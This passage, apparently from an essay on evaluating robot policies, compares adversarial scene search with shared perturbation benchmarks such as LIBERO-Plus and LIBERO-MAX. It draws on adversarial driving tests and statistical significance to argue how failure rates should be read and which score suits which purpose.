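On the scenes that Q-DEG found, π0-FAST succeeds 54.8% of the time, OpenVLA-OFT 47.2% and π0.5 38.0%. The order is reversed on LIBERO-Plus, where all three run the same variants and π0-FAST scores 61.6%, OpenVLA-OFT 69.6% and π0.5 84.6%. Zhao and colleagues also describe π0.5 as the hardest of the three to break. Its score on the Q-DEG scenes is low because Q-DEG built a separate set of scenes against each policy and ran that policy on its own set.

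Q-DEG's scoring rule also makes the scores harder to interpret. It favours scenes in which the target policy fails about 63% of the time, whatever the policy's strength, so a perfectly successful search would give every policy a success rate near 37%. π0.5's success rate of 38.0% is close to that figure and may reflect how well the search worked more than how fragile the policy is.

A shared test set avoids the problem if nobody uses the competing policies' results to choose its scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose the cases for LIBERO-MAX without using such results. They also provide an 800-case subset that takes a tenth of the work and reproduced the full set's success rates to within 2.4 percentage points. Because every policy runs the same cases, a tester can compare two policies on the cases where only one succeeds, which is more sensitive than comparing totals.

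Cross-testing keeps the benefit of a search. The tester runs a search against each policy and then tests every policy on every set. In an invented example with a weak policy A and a strong policy B, the success rates might be:

| | Scenes found against A | Scenes found against B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 55% | 10% |
| Policy B | 90% | 38% |

A does worse than B even on the scenes that the search chose because B fails there, which is strong evidence that B is better. B's lead on the other set is weaker evidence, because the search chose those scenes to defeat A. Comparing A's 55% with B's 38% would wrongly favor A, because those scores come from different sets. If each policy had won on the set built against the other, the tester could compare them on scenes found against a third policy.

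To compare how hard policies are to break, a tester can run the same search against each one for the same number of rollouts, say 3,200, and count the failing scenes that new rollouts confirm. The count has to include feasible scenes in which the policy always fails. Zhao and colleagues discard these scenes, which is why uniform sampling gave them no usable scenes for π0-FAST and 179 for the stronger π0.5.

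### The failure rate depends on the tester

A failure rate also depends on the adversary. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) tested a simulated car's decision-making software while a second car drove ahead of it. The second car used five strategies, with 1,000 runs each and starting states spread evenly over the same range. A rear-end collision counted as a failure.

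| What the car ahead does | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop | 5.1% |
| Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes | 16.4% |
| Predicts the tested car's path and gets in its way | 22.0% |
| Follows a network trained to cause collisions | 40.7% |

The tested software was the same in every row, so a manufacturer reporting 3.9% and a critic reporting 40.7% could both be telling the truth.

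Weng and colleagues found that a car that is safe against the trained network is not always safe against the milder strategies. In one case, the other car started in the next lane, ten metres ahead of the tested car and moving much faster. Under the trained network, it cut in at once, and the tested car had time to stop. Under the simpler cut-in strategy, it cut in later and caused a crash. About 7% of the starting states were safe against the trained network but unsafe against the simpler strategy. They argue that one tester should be called more aggressive than another only if every state that is safe against it is also safe against the other.

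They also prove that no search order is best for every possible system. For example, if a policy either always fails or always succeeds in each of three scenes, there are eight possible policies. If all eight are equally likely, half of them fail in whichever scene the tester tries first. After a failure there, half of the remaining four fail in any scene the tester tries next. Past outcomes don't help predict failures in untested scenes, so a search that uses them does no better than a fixed order.

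Real policies are more regular than this. If a robot misses a bowl placed four centimetres to the left, it will probably miss one placed at four and a half, and CMA-ES and learned failure predictors exploit this regularity. The theorem therefore does not contradict their results, but it is a reason not to assume that a search that works well on one policy will work well on the next. Weng and colleagues give an example with two controllers for the two-legged robot Cassie. One fell most easily when pushed from behind on the left, and the other was weak in a different direction, so each needed a different search order. Stronger pushes were also not always worse. In one state, the first controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell at 10.

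Robot arms show a similar dependence. Zhang and colleagues used two fixed settings for each event in LIBERO-MAX, and π0.5's success rate under a camera shift differed by 35.6 percentage points between the two settings. The scenes also differed, so the size of the shift may not explain the whole difference. A published failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the search space, the size of the permitted changes, the search method and its budget.

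### Choosing a score for the purpose

A shared list of perturbations, such as LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-MAX, is the best way to compare policies, provided the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Many published gaps may not be. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues could show statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims of a new best result on standard LIBERO. A model with 0.09 billion parameters that couldn't read the instruction scored at or near the best result on the same benchmark, so a high score there doesn't prove that a policy follows instructions.

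Fixed lists also become less informative as developers tune their policies to them. On another benchmark, CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions from the same range that the training data covered, and the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Perturbation lists can have the same problem, particularly when developers train on the same kinds of perturbations. Testing on new scenes drawn by the same rules would reveal it.

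To estimate risk in use, a tester has to weight each condition by how often it occurs. Take π0.5's scores on standard LIBERO (96.9%) and on the light and camera variants of LIBERO-Plus (96.1% and 72.0%). In a workplace where the light has changed in one rollout out of five and the camera has moved in one out of a hundred, the expected success rate is

$$0.79 \times 96.9\% + 0.20 \times 96.1\% + 0.01 \times 72.0\% \approx 96.5\%.$$

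If the camera has moved in half of all rollouts and nothing else changes, the estimate drops to 84.5%. Both figures assume that real changes are about as large as the simulated ones and never occur together. The total LIBERO-Plus score is not an estimate of risk, because it weights each factor by its number of variants. A success rate on scenes found by search is even less suitable as an estimate of risk, unless the tester corrects it by importance sampling.

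A search is better than a fixed benchmark for finding faults to repair, because it concentrates on the policy being tested and can reach combinations that no fixed list contains. Its useful output is a set of scenes, each with its exact settings, the number of failures in new rollouts, and some evidence that the task can be done there. The average success rate over those scenes matters little, because a better search would lower it even if the policy stayed the same.
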